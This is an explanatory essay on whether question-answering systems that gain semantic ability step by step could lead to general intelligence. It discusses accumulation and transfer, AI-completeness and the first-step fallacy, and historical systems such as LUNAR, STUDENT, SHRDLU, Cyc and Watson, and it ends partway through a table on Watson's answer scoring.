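# Whether narrow question-answering systems that gain semantics incrementally can bridge to general intelligence

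## The argument from narrow systems to general intelligence, and the objection

A question-answering system is a program that answers questions asked in ordinary language, such as "What is the capital of Peru?" Researchers have built such programs since the 1960s. The early ones each covered a single subject, using a vocabulary and rules written by hand. Most current ones are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The programs have gradually come to handle more of what words and sentences mean, and people in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where that leads. Some think these gains will add up to general intelligence. Others think that understanding a sentence as a person does, including its context and what it leaves unsaid, is a separate and far harder problem, and that even many successes with easier questions have little bearing on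 it.

Semantics is what words and sentences mean, including what would make a sentence true. "Which countries in South America have no coast?" has two right answers, Bolivia and Paraguay, and a program that skips the word "no" will return the other ten countries. Pragmatics is what a speaker means by a sentence in a given situation, beyond its literal meaning. Someone who asks "Can you tell me when the next train leaves?" wants the departure time, although "yes" answers the literal question. An expression is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings, as "bank" does in "Where is the nearest bank?" A question is underspecified if it lacks a detail on which the answer depends. For example, "Who won the World Cup?" doesn't specify the sport or the year. People fill such gaps with world knowledge, the facts about how things are and behave that writers assume their readers know.

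A narrow system works in one domain or on one kind of task and needs new engineering for another. An airline's program may reliably answer "Which flights to Denver leave before nine?" but be unable to answer "Will I need a coat there?" General intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, the broad range of cognitive tasks that people can. Answering "How do I get my grandmother, who can't climb stairs, to a wedding in Denver by noon?" requires some of this ability, because it involves making a plan, guessing a few things about airports and churches, and probably asking a question in return.

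The number of questions a program can answer is a poor guide to whether it is narrow or general. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) points out that a pocket calculator already solves a nearly infinite number of problems, but they are all of one type. Generality depends on the range of types, so the airline's program is also narrow, even if it can answer ten million different questions about departures. The target of human-level intelligence is vague too. The first discussion post of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online group that began reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in September 2014, lists what "human-level" leaves open: whether the machine may cost more than a human worker, which humans it has to match, and whether daydreaming counts as a task. A machine that at least matched people in every skill would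 also be far better than them in many, so it might not look human-level.

### Three premises

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that the range of problems machines could handle would grow until it matched the range people had worked on. A similar prediction about question-answering systems rests on three premises.

1. Accumulation: gains in semantic ability add up, so that builders do not have to start again at each step.
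2. Transfer: an ability that a system gains on one task or domain improves its performance on others.
3. Sufficiency: broad enough language ability brings the rest of general intelligence with it.

Any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

Incremental gains may not accumulate into general intelligence, even if a program that practises on medical questions also gets better at legal ones, and even if full command of language would bring every other ability with it. The program's builders may still find that their design cannot represent time, so it can't interpret "before the merger", and that fixing this requires a new design that can reuse nothing from the old one. A commenter under Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *After critical event W happens, they still won’t believe you* thought that AI as a whole had this problem. Programmers could write hundreds of thousands of lines of code for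 one challenge and achieve great things, but the next challenge "requires a repeat of the heroic efforts". The early vision of AI was a single robot that could drive, cook, play the violin and win at chess. The commenter wrote that separate robots for each task would have counted as failure, and that people actually had a separate hand-made program for each board game.

If accumulation holds but transfer fails, a team can add geography to its program, then train times, then tax law, without losing anything it has added. But the tenth subject takes as much labour as the first, so the team runs out of money long before it has covered every subject. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, treated transfer as an unsolved problem. Mitchell argued that a machine that had learned something in the human sense could use it in a different context, and that machines often could not. Machines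 had by then outscored people on tests such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and General Language Understanding Evaluation. These scores did not show transfer, because the tests covered only limited versions of the skills they were named for, and many let a machine succeed through statistical shortcuts that would not help it on other tests.

Sufficiency concerns the result of incremental progress, while the other two concern the progress itself. A program might improve steadily, with each subject helping the next, until it could discuss anything as well as a person can, and still be unable to learn a new card game by playing it or to keep a plan going for a week. *Language and Thought* (2025) gives a reason to expect otherwise, arguing that natural language makes general reasoning computationally tractable. Realistic video contains a lot of irrelevant detail from which a system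 cannot easily abstract, whereas a sentence conveys just the kinds of things that people care about, in very little data and on any subject. A neural network that works on language therefore gets a compact encoding of nearly everything, which makes general inference feasible.

On the other side, *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* holds that language models appear to solve many different problems only because people have worked out how to cast those problems in a single form, the paraphrase of training text. Both papers say that putting a problem into words is a large part of solving it, but they differ over whether to credit the system or the people who formulate the problem. In practice, they would divide over whether a system can take a situation that nobody has yet described and find the useful description itself. If it can, language ability has brought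 something more with it, but if people must always supply the description, language ability is not sufficient for general intelligence.

### A discussion on LessWrong

All of these premises came up in an argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. It began in the comments on *Will AGI surprise the world?*, a post from 21 June 2014 about whether scientists and governments would see artificial general intelligence (AGI) coming. A software developer who had studied the subject privately predicted AGI in one to two decades, or two to five years with enough money, arguing that the parts already existed and only needed to be assembled. The developer's main example was OpenCog, an open-source project that links many narrow techniques through a shared internal language. Another participant agreed that the parts existed but thought assembling them was the hard part, much as scientists know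 what many modules of the brain do without knowing how they work together.

A computer scientist who had recently been in a doctoral programme in machine learning and natural language processing (NLP) was more doubtful. The commenter described the broadest knowledge bases, such as Google's Knowledge Graph, a huge store of facts about people, places and things, as built on "a hodge-podge of text parsing and logical inference techniques". The commenter considered them very useful and thought their success showed that a lot of knowledge that looks deep is shallow. In the commenter's view, they also showed how hard it is to handle knowledge that really is deep, meaning knowledge that relies on complex models of the world. For example, a store of facts can record that a town has one bridge, but working out which shops will run out of milk if the bridge closes takes a model of roads, deliveries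 and refrigerators, because no one will have entered the answer as a fact.

This comment is better than a plain dismissal because half of it favours the optimists. If much apparent depth turns out to be shallow, then a collection of facts can achieve more than anyone could reasonably have expected. But the comment gives no reason to believe that the collection will become a model once it is large enough.

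A commenter further down the same thread took the optimistic view, arguing that narrow AI was still the bottleneck and that "a feedback loop of development especially in the area of NLP" would eventually solve the hardest problems. The comment does not describe the loop. Presumably better language processing lets a program extract more knowledge from text, and that knowledge then improves its language processing. This would combine accumulation and transfer, and the idea has some merit. But the loop can stall if each round yields only shallow facts, because the program then starts the next round with more facts and the same inability to think about the bridge. The commenter added that scale or better language modules alone would not be a solution for OpenCog, which in the commenter's opinion also lacked any strong technique for modifying itself.

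A third position was that human language is irrelevant. One participant wrote that an early AGI need not be able to parse it, since "An AGI is an alien" that might come to interpret human thoughts only late in its growth. The developer's own design had no language component. It would receive its goals in an artificial notation, a cross between a programming language and Lojban (a constructed language with a grammar based on logic), and would later work out English by itself. Someone replied that a general intelligence must by definition be good at the cognitive tasks that people are good at. The developer answered that it need only be able to become good at them. This position doesn't contradict the sufficiency claim, which says that language ability is enough for general intelligence, not that it is necessary. A working design without language would only add a second route. The position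 does weaken the practical case for going through language, and anyone who holds that general intelligence *must* come by way of language has to answer it.

Nobody could check the developer's design, because the developer considered it too dangerous to publish. Doctoral training also counts for little in forecasting, since a review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which the developer cited, had found little difference between the AI predictions of experts and those of everyone else. One forecast in the thread can now be tested. A sceptic called it completely unrealistic that a machine would write code at the level of a human programmer within two to five years, and gave twenty years as the bare minimum. The sceptic asked whether the developer's system could write FizzBuzz (a beginner's exercise) from a description in English, or compete respectably in a programming contest. Language models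 now do both, well inside the twenty years, so the sceptic was right to reject the two-to-five-year estimate but set the minimum too high. These models came out of natural language processing, as the believer in the feedback loop might have hoped, and did not build on OpenCog.

### Why early gains may not predict later ones

The objection to the argument rests on how narrow systems succeed, not on anyone's forecast. They succeed largely by avoiding the difficulty of working out context, which their builders settle in advance. In an airline's program, "Washington" is an airport, "first class" is a cabin, and every user wants a flight. If the builders widen the program to cover more of life, "Washington" may also mean a city, a state, a president or a government, and "first class" may also mean a stamp, a degree or the first lesson of the day.

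A sentence containing *n* ambiguous words with *k* senses each has *k*ⁿ combinations of senses, and grammar adds further ambiguities. Five words with two senses each give 32 combinations, and five with four senses each give 1,024. People use the situation and their knowledge of the world to discard nearly all of these combinations without noticing. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already based a case against fully automatic translation on one short sentence that a machine could not read correctly without such knowledge.

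Wider coverage therefore multiplies the possible readings and removes the fixed setting that used to determine which one was meant. What the narrow program did well becomes a smaller and smaller share of the job. Eventually the system would need what Lenci (2023), in *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems*, calls the hallmark of human language understanding, a general ability to understand and produce a potentially unlimited number of utterances and to "master any possible communicative situation". No builder can settle every possible situation in advance. On this view, a good record in narrow domains mainly shows how well the builders chose their domains.

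The expert systems of the 1980s fit this account closely. These programs ran on rules written by human specialists, and they failed in new situations because, according to Mitchell, the specialists had relied on subconscious common sense that they never put into the rules. Developers can patch each failure, but there is no obvious limit to how many they will find.

The objection is incomplete because wider coverage brings more clues for choosing among readings, as well as more readings. For example, a program that covers only flights cannot use the word "envelope" two lines earlier to tell which "first class" is meant, but one that also covers mail can. The objection holds only if readings grow faster than clues, which it does not establish. That was a fair assumption for hand-written systems, because someone had to write each clue too. A system that learns from text gains clues as its coverage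 grows, and whether readings or clues grow faster is an empirical question.

The objection concerns accumulation and transfer. A person can also raise it and still accept sufficiency, the claim that a machine with complete command of language would have general intelligence. Many who call language understanding the hardest problem in AI accept that claim.

### The first-step fallacy

Companies and journalists often describe an advance on one task as a first step towards something larger. Mitchell collects examples: the chess computer Deep Blue was called the first step of a revolution, IBM introduced Watson, its program for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as "a first step into cognitive systems", and the language model GPT-3 was called a step toward general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s on, called such reasoning the first-step fallacy, a term that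 in 2012 he credited to Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so even a trivial improvement brings them closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a landing on the moon.

The monkey's mistake is obvious because everyone knows how far away the moon is and how tall trees grow. Nobody had that kind of knowledge about AI in the 1960s. Other first steps did lead further, as commenters under *After critical event W happens, they still won't believe you* recalled. The Wright brothers managed only a short flight in good weather, and aviation followed. Sputnik did little more than transmit a radio signal, and twelve years later there were men on the moon. Engineers could build on the rocketry that launched Sputnik, whereas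 no one can extend a tree. Which comparison fits question-answering systems depends on whether accumulation and transfer hold, and calling the argument a fallacy doesn't settle that.

What the charge does establish is easiest to see in terms of odds. Let *G* be the hypothesis that the present path leads to general intelligence, and *E* an early success. By Bayes' rule,

odds of *G* after *E* = odds of *G* before *E* × P(*E* | *G*) / P(*E* | not *G*).

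Suppose *G* starts at 20 per cent. If success in a toy domain had a 95 per cent chance of happening on a path that leads to general intelligence and a 90 per cent chance on one that does not, it would raise *G* to only about 21 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Bar-Hillel's point that toy domains are easy on either kind of path, so success in them barely helps distinguish the two. A result with a 60 per cent chance on the path that leads to general intelligence and a 10 per cent chance on the other would raise *G* from 20 to 60 per cent. Good performance in domains for which nobody engineered the system might be such a result. Early success therefore does not prove later success, and is sometimes barely evidence for it, but it is never evidence of later failure.

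In the same 2012 article, Dreyfus went further and wrote that there was no reason to think that AI was making progress towards its goal, or even that the goal was possible. The first-step fallacy does not support that conclusion, which needs separate arguments, and Dreyfus's opponents had been criticizing his separate arguments for decades. In a memo titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused him of taking his own inability to imagine how to carry out an algorithm as a reason to believe that no algorithm could do the job. Papert was scathing and not always fair, but the error he described is real. It is the reverse of the first-step fallacy, because it treats a failure to picture the last step as evidence that there is none, rather than treating a first step as evidence that the last will follow. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*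 (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Dreyfus's criticism among five famous predictions, alongside the hopeful plans of the Dartmouth conference that launched the field. That classification seems right, because both were predictions about what machines would do, and results can settle them in a way that analogies cannot.

### AI-completeness

Researchers often say that understanding language is "AI-complete", meaning that it is as hard as building general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-completeness, which has an exact definition in the theory of computation. One problem reduces to another if a fast procedure can turn every instance of the first into an instance of the second, so that a solver for the second also solves the first. A problem in the class NP (roughly, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly) is NP-complete if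 every problem in NP reduces to it. An efficient solution to one NP-complete problem would therefore give efficient solutions to them all. Erik Mueller made a similar claim for AI in his 1987 thesis, that a solution to any one AI-complete problem would make it possible to solve all the others. Roman Yampolskiy later proposed a formal definition of AI-completeness, with human beings as the standard for what is solvable, but most AI problems are not stated precisely enough for anyone to apply it.

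A participant in the *Superintelligence Reading Group* found the notion "quite seductive" because it has the prestige of reductions by association, but had never seen anybody describe a reduction for language, that is, explain how to use an AI with perfect language understanding to produce another that proved theorems or did philosophy. In the participant's summary, the usual argument was that this problem and AI in general are both very hard and nobody can solve either, so they must be the same. The participant objected that this didn't show how solving one would make the other easy.

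The comment then distinguishes two meanings of "AI-complete". In the timing sense, a problem is AI-complete if programmers will not solve it before general intelligence exists. In the reuse sense, it is AI-complete if people could fairly easily turn a solution into general intelligence. The participant thought perfect machine translation was probably AI-complete in the timing sense but doubted that it was in the reuse sense.

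The argument from narrow systems depends on which sense is meant. The reuse sense is a strong form of sufficiency, and a bridge from language to general intelligence needs something like it. The timing sense provides no such bridge. If it is true of language, full language understanding will arrive with general intelligence or after it, and progress on question answering may stop well short of both. An optimist and a sceptic can therefore both call language AI-complete, in different senses, and disagree about whether to keep building question-answering systems.

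Claims in the timing sense have a poor record. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled Douglas Hofstadter's prediction, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Translation was once a standard example of an AI-complete problem, but in 2021 Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had proved relatively easy for machines. A defender can fall back on the word "perfect", but if the threshold moves each time a machine approaches it, the claim no longer predicts much.

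Two replies to the reading-group comment were meant to supply the missing step in the argument. According to the first, language is involved in every part of human thought, so nobody could master it without mastering the rest. According to the second, true language understanding is AI-complete "in a rather trivial sense", because a machine needs most of a competent person's other abilities to match a competent speaker. The second reply is probably correct, but it doesn't help the optimist's case. If understanding language requires those other abilities, somebody has to build them or a system has to learn them along the way, and "language understanding" becomes a name for the whole task rather than a way to start on it.

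The participant who raised the doubt also suggested how a real reduction might work. One would take the system with perfect language comprehension and teach it everything else in words, as one teaches a child. The steps at which the lessons failed would show what language leaves out. Something close to the first half of that experiment has since taken place. Language models follow instructions in plain English and prove theorems, which was the participant's own example. But their makers also trained them on mathematics, so it is unclear from the theorems how much language ability alone contributed.

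## Translating questions into database queries

The earliest method of giving a program semantics has four steps. The program parses the question to work out its grammatical structure. It then maps that structure to a logical form, a formal expression of the question's meaning that a program can run or reason with. Finally, it runs the logical form against a database or a model of some situation and prints the result. Because the builders write every rule by hand, it is easy to see where the meaning comes from and what happens when someone asks about a different subject.

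*Baseball* (Green, Wolf and colleagues, 1961) describes one of the first programs of this kind. BASEBALL stored the date, place, teams and scores of every American League game for one year, and it turned each question into a list of attributes and values. "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" became Place = ?, Team = Red Sox, Month = July, Day = 7. The program then looked for games that matched the list and printed the missing place. Its dictionary could leave "play" without a meaning because the data contained only games that teams had played. "Boston" could mean the city or the Red Sox, and a short routine chose between the two. Because so little was ambiguous, BASEBALL could answer millions of different questions, as long as each had only one clause and no words such as "and", "not" or "most".

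### One question to LUNAR

LUNAR, which William Woods and colleagues built for NASA in the early 1970s, let geologists ask about the chemistry of Apollo 11's moon rocks. It had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of 13,000 chemical analyses. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) works through the question "What is the average modal plagioclase concentration for lunar samples that contain rubidium?" Plagioclase is a common mineral, and its "modal" concentration means its concentration in each sample as a whole.

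The parser finds the verb "is" and the phrases nested inside the subject. "That contain rubidium" modifies "samples", "for lunar samples that contain rubidium" modifies "concentration", and the concentration is the quantity to average.

Next come the rules of interpretation, each of which pairs a pattern with an action. The rule for "contain" applies only if the subject is a sample, the verb is "have" or "contain", and the object is an element, an oxide or an isotope. Its action is to produce CONTAIN(*x*, *y*). The dictionary gives RB as the database's code for rubidium, so "that contain rubidium" becomes CONTAIN(*x*, RB). Another rule turns "modal plagioclase concentration" into DATALINE(*x*, OVERALL, PLAG), which stands for the lines of the table that report plagioclase in sample *x* as a whole. If the geologist had not mentioned any samples, this rule would have filled in "every sample"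 by default. The rules for "average" and "what is" add an averaging function and a command to print. In simplified notation, the resulting logical form is:

PRINTOUT (AVERAGE of DATALINE(*x*, OVERALL, PLAG), for every *x* in SAMPLES such that CONTAIN(*x*, RB))

This is also a program. SAMPLES supplies the samples one at a time, CONTAIN checks each for rubidium, DATALINE fetches the plagioclase measurements for those that have it, AVERAGE averages them, and PRINTOUT prints the answer. Woods called the approach procedural semantics. It adapted the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea that the meaning of a sentence lies in the conditions under which it is true. In LUNAR, the meaning of "contain" is a procedure that takes a sample and a substance and returns true or false.

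A logical form can distinguish meanings that a keyword search would confuse. "Every sample contains some element" allows a different element for each sample, whereas "There is some element that every sample contains" requires the same element in all of them. LUNAR's notation marks the difference by the order of "every" and "some". The parts also combine in ways the builders did not plan. The program could count anything it could list, so "How many minerals are there?" needed no extra work. Within one subject, gains in semantic ability did accumulate.

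In a 1971 demonstration, LUNAR answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly. Another 12 per cent failed because of clerical mistakes, such as wrong dictionary entries, and only 10 per cent because of serious problems in parsing or interpretation. The people asking had no instructions on phrasing, so the result was impressive for 1971. But the questions all concerned the contents of the database, and the organisers excluded comparatives (such as "more titanium than"), which the program could not yet handle. The project's final report, which Vice quotes, also excluded questions that call for "evaluation, judgment, or conclusions", such as whether the moon has a hot core. LUNAR never went into regular use, so nobody knows how it would have done with geologists who relied on it every day.

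### Equations and blocks

*Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System* (Bobrow, 1964) applied the method to school algebra. Bobrow's program, STUDENT, turned the sentences of a word problem into equations and solved them instead of searching a database. *STUDENT*, a textbook chapter about the program, gives an example in which Tom runs 45 advertisements and his number of customers is twice the square of 20 per cent of that number. The equations are *c* = 2 × (0.2 × *a*)² and *a* = 45, so Tom gets 162 customers.

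STUDENT could do this with almost no knowledge of what the words were about. It changed "is" to an equals sign and treated long phrases as variable names. Charniak (1968), in *CARPS, a Program Which Solves Calculus Word Problems*, describes a problem that gives a car's fuel consumption as 15 miles per gallon and the distance from Boston to New York as 250 miles, and asks how many gallons a trip between the two cities takes. STUDENT answered 16.66. Charniak pointed out that it would have given the same answer if the question had asked about a trip between Paris and Peking. The program put the distance from the problem into its stored formula and could not check whether it was the distance between the cities in the question.

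SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970, could make that kind of connection within a tiny world. It carried out commands and answered questions about a simulated table with blocks, pyramids and a box. Its main advance was in working out which object a phrase referred to. If the user said "the pyramid" when the scene contained several, SHRDLU could take the phrase to mean one the user had just mentioned, and otherwise replied that it did not know which one the user meant. In one exchange, the user told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and "put it into the box". The program did so and reported its assumption that "it" meant the taller block.

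SHRDLU could also use the scene to work out what a speaker meant by an ambiguous sentence. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean putting the pyramid that is on the block into the box, or putting the pyramid onto the block that is in the box. If no blue pyramid is on a block, only the second reading makes sense, and a program can check that. This use of context worked because SHRDLU had a complete record of everything on the table and everything that anyone had said about it.

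### Why a new subject took a new program

All four programs benefited from a narrow subject, which settled most word meanings in advance and, as Charniak noted, let the builders handle only part of English grammar and vocabulary. For example, BASEBALL gave "play" no meaning, and STUDENT took "is" to mean equality. The narrowness became a drawback when somebody wanted to move to another subject.

Green and colleagues and Bobrow each described their program as a first step, the phrase that Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus distrusted. Bobrow thought it would be quite easy to add enough calculus to STUDENT to solve problems about rates of change, such as how fast the top of a sliding ladder moves. Four years later Charniak took on such problems. The calculus was easy because a colleague had already written routines for it, but reading the problems was hard. With one exception, STUDENT turned each simple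 sentence into a complete equation and had no other way of storing information. "A ship is traveling east" contains information needed for the solution but doesn't give an equation. Charniak kept Bobrow's general plan but wrote a new program, CARPS, which built up a separate record for each object.

CARPS solved 14 problems, but its failures are more informative. It solved a problem in which the foot of a ladder was "moving away from the house" at two feet per second. To Charniak's surprise, it failed on a version that omitted "from the house", because it required a direction for every velocity. People familiar with ladders assume the direction without noticing. Two other problems depended on the meaning of "from". A barge 24 feet from a dock is 24 feet away horizontally, even if the dock is ten feet higher than the deck, but a kite 250 feet from a boy is 250 feet away along a slanting line.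 Charniak's explanation is that docks extend down to the level of the boat, while kites do not extend down to the boy. A rule about "from" would have to mention docks and kites, because no rule of grammar distinguishes the two cases.

Extending a program's subject matter could also create new ambiguities. Bobrow considered giving STUDENT the abilities of SIR, a program that stored facts such as that a nose is part of a person. "Tom has 3 fish" could then be interpreted as an equation or as a fact about Tom's possessions. Bobrow suggested checking whether all the other sentences fitted one of the two models, and storing both interpretations if that didn't resolve the ambiguity. This is a sensible remedy for two models, but a program with two hundred would need a better way to determine what a text is about.

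### How readings multiply

Longer sentences cause trouble even if every word in them has only one meaning. In "saw the man in the park with the telescope", the phrase "in the park" can go with "man" or "saw", and "with the telescope" can go with "park", "man" or "saw". That makes six combinations, but English grammar normally excludes one of them. If "in the park" goes with "saw", then "with the telescope" cannot reach back past it to "man". Five structures remain:

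- The man was in the park, and the park had the telescope.
- The man was in the park, and he had the telescope.
- The man was in the park, and somebody saw him through the telescope.
- The seeing took place in the park, and the park had the telescope.
- The seeing took place in the park, through the telescope.

Church and Patil, in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* (1982), worked out how fast the number grows. Each structure corresponds to a way of grouping the phrases in pairs, and mathematicians already had a formula for the number of such groupings, the Catalan numbers:

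Catalan(*m*) = (2*m*)! / (*m*! × (*m* + 1)!)

A verb and its object followed by *n* prepositional phrases have Catalan(*n* + 1) possible structures. The telescope sentence has two prepositional phrases, so it has Catalan(3) = 720 / (6 × 24) = 5 structures.

| Prepositional phrases after the object | Structures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 42 |

As sentences get longer, each added prepositional phrase multiplies the number of possible structures by nearly four, and ten phrases give 58,786. Church and Patil tested their prediction on a parser called EQSP, using sentences such as "It was the number of products of products". The phrases in these sentences can attach only to nouns, not to the verb, so *n* phrases have Catalan(*n*) structures. For nine phrases the formula gives 4,862, and the parser found exactly that many.

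A larger vocabulary makes this worse. Church and Patil considered the words "to total with products near profits" in the middle of a sentence. The phrases can attach in five ways if "total" is a noun and in two if it is a verb. A program whose dictionary lists only the noun therefore has five structures to consider, and adding the verb gives it seven. With one more phrase, it has 19. Adding words to the program's dictionary improves its English but also gives it more ways to misread a sentence it used to handle.

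Parsers could already represent all the structures compactly, without listing them one by one, and Church and Patil proposed a faster way to do this, so these numbers do not show that the task is hopeless. Their method could not choose among the structures, however. They wrote that until other information arrives, the program can do little more than note that the sentence is ambiguous. LUNAR's parser could choose, and in a telescope sentence like this one it correctly attached "with a telescope" to "saw" once somebody had entered the fact that people can see with optical instruments. But that fact does not help with "saw the man with the dog", for which somebody has to enter another.

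Shortcuts that are harmless in a narrow program can also cause errors in a wider one. LUNAR's rules let "over the breccias" (breccias are a kind of rock) modify "concentration", as a convenient way to handle "the average concentration of silicon over the breccias". So the rules also accepted "the concentration of silicon over S10046", where S10046 is a single sample, although nobody would say it. Woods observed that this hardly matters while sentences are simple, since users rarely type such things. But a more complicated sentence can validly contain the same sequence of words, and the parser may then misinterpret it. Earlier rules may therefore need revision as the system grows, which is a problem for the accumulation premise.

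### Cyc

Charniak concluded that understanding language would take a great deal of real-world knowledge, but had no plan for supplying it. Douglas Lenat's plan was Cyc, a project he started in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, in logic, for any program to use. It was meant to provide the deep knowledge that the LessWrong commenter found missing from Google's Knowledge Graph.

Lenat and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum argued that a program cannot just read an encyclopedia, because encyclopedias leave out what every reader knows, such as that a ladder falls down rather than up. Without this knowledge, a program will misread much of the rest. New facts are also easier to learn when they are close to familiar ones, so a program with very little knowledge learns slowly or not at all, but it can learn faster as its knowledge grows. They therefore proposed that people enter knowledge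 by hand until the program has enough to read for itself. After that, it would learn mostly by reading, and people would help only when it got stuck. Lenat expected this change after roughly a decade.

This argument is much better than the hope that many small successes will add up, because it explains why progress might look poor for years and then speed up, and it gives accumulation a definite purpose, which is to reach the point where the program can take over. It also yields a prediction. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the work would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc contained about 24.5 million rules and other assertions, covering about 1.5 million concepts, and had taken more than 1,000 person-years. Many of these entries were simple facts, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but the project had still gone far beyond the original estimate.

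The changeover did not come. In the 2000s Cyc's developers had it search the web for missing facts and translate the results into logic, but people still had to review what it found. Lenat's company, Cycorp, did find customers. At the Cleveland Clinic, for example, Cyc helped researchers search a database of heart patients by translating their English questions into logical fragments and combining these into a query. This work was useful, and much like what LUNAR had done for geologists.

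Cyc may still have been short of the threshold, but it also faced a difficulty that more entries would not obviously remove. Common sense as a whole contains contradictions. For example, vampires do not exist, yet Dracula is a vampire. Lenat's team therefore divided the knowledge into "microtheories", each internally consistent, so that facts about novels and facts about the world could coexist. A program reading a new sentence then has to find the right microtheory for it, which again requires working out the context.

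Language models eventually learned by reading, but they did not start from Cyc's store of common sense. In 2023, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed combining the two, using Cyc's explicit reasoning to compensate for the unreliability of language models. This may prove valuable, but it gives Cyc a different role from its original one, which was to make reading possible through hand-entered knowledge.

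### What carried over between subjects

The best evidence on accumulation comes from Woods, who used the same approach on four subjects. The first was airline schedules. To test whether the method was general, Woods then chose a database that nobody had designed for question answering, the grammar that the program itself used for parsing. The method also worked on questions about the grammar, such as how many connections leave a given state. The third subject was moon rocks, and the fourth was business trips and travel budgets. The first three systems used the same technique to turn a parsed sentence into a logical form. The travel system kept the same basic structure, but its grammar produced the logical form directly during parsing, without a separate syntax tree. This is a substantial achievement, and it shows that such work accumulates at least to some extent.

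The vocabulary built for one subject did not carry over to another. Woods wrote that builders had to specify new predicates (such as CONTAIN), functions, classes of objects, commands and names of individual things for each application. Green and colleagues hoped that most of BASEBALL would remain intact if it were switched to voting records, but they expected to write new routines for the new vocabulary and admitted that they could not be sure until they had tried. Bobrow wrote that the only way to extend the semantics of STUDENT, or of any other question-answering system he had reviewed, was to add more code.

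Transfer to new subjects went less well than accumulation. Woods learned a lot from each system and built the next one better, but the programs gained nothing from practice. LUNAR could have answered a million questions about rocks without getting any better at questions about travel. Moving to a new subject also still took work. In the mid-1980s Woods's former employer, the research company BBN, installed a large question-answering system called IRUS at a naval centre. *Out of the Laboratory*, by Weischedel, Walker and colleagues, reports that BBN supplied the centre with software for building new dictionary entries and new case frames, which specify the kinds of subject and object that each verb can take. This let the customer do some of the work, but a person still had to define the Navy's vocabulary for the program.

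## How Watson scored candidate answers

LUNAR had to turn a question into a logical form before it could look for the answer. In a second method, the program collects many possible answers from a large amount of text, scores each on many kinds of evidence, and gives the one with the best total, without ever settling on one full meaning for the question. The best-known example is Watson, which IBM built to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* In February 2011 it beat the show's two most successful contestants, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter.

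On *Jeopardy!*, three contestants see a category and a clue, and the first to press a buzzer may answer. A wrong answer costs money. The clues can be about nearly anything, so nobody could write rules and a database for every subject. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, took a random sample of 20,000 clues and found 2,500 different words for the kind of answer wanted, such as "country" or "maneuver". The 200 most common words covered less than half of the clues. Watson could look up the answer in a database, as LUNAR did, for fewer than 2 per cent of the clues.

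### One clue, from search to evidence

Ferrucci and colleagues discuss the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country". The answer is Argentina, but Bolivia is a tempting mistake. IBM's DeepQA design handles such a clue in several stages.

The program first parses the clue and picks out the word that gives the type of answer, here "country". At this stage the word is only a label, and the program needs no information about what a country is. It also marks "this country" as the phrase the answer should replace, and searches for relations it can identify, such as one place bordering another.

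Watson then searches its store of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, using several search engines at once. Titles of the documents and names in the passages it finds become candidate answers. For a few kinds of answer, including countries, it can also take candidates from a fixed list. This stage produces several hundred candidates, most of them wrong. The designers accepted that because later stages can discard wrong candidates but cannot add an answer the search missed. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 per cent of clues, and Watson could not answer the rest correctly.

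A quick filter reduces the candidates to about 100. The program then searches again for each one, adding the candidate to the words of the clue. This finds some passages about Chile, borders and Argentina, and others about Chile, borders and Bolivia. More than 50 scoring components then assess this evidence. Bolivia gets higher scores from simple search because the news often covered its border dispute with Chile. Argentina scores higher on geography, how well the passages match the clue, and the reliability of the sources.

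The scorers differ in how much meaning they take into account. Another clue reads "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and Watson found a passage saying that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. Both names appear in the same sentence, so counting shared words cannot distinguish the two men, but a scorer that compares logical forms can match the clue's "he" with Nixon, since each is the person pardoned. Watson used logical forms as only one kind of evidence, which other kinds could outweigh.

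Watson learned some of its semantics from text. In slides also titled *Building Watson*, Ferrucci (2010), who led the project, used a clue about the liquid that cushions a cell's nucleus. The answer is cytoplasm, but Watson initially scored cytoplasm only 0.2 for being a liquid, against 0.7 for plasma. One passage called cytoplasm a fluid, and Watson had learned from large amounts of text that people often use "fluid" for liquids. Cyc's staff would have entered that fact by hand.

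### From scores to a confidence

Because there are hundreds of scores for each candidate, the program needs a way to combine them. Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, describe a surprisingly simple one. Watson multiplied each score by a weight, added up the results, and added a fixed offset:

*E* = offset + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here each *x* is a score and each *w* is its weight. A logistic function then converted *E*, which can be any number, into a confidence between 0 and 1:

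confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−*E*))

The confidence is 0.5 when *E* is 0, and it approaches 1 as *E* increases and 0 as *E* decreases. The following scores and weights for the Chile clue, and the offset of −4.5, are invented.

| Evidence | Weight | Argentina's score | Bolivia's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity in searches | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
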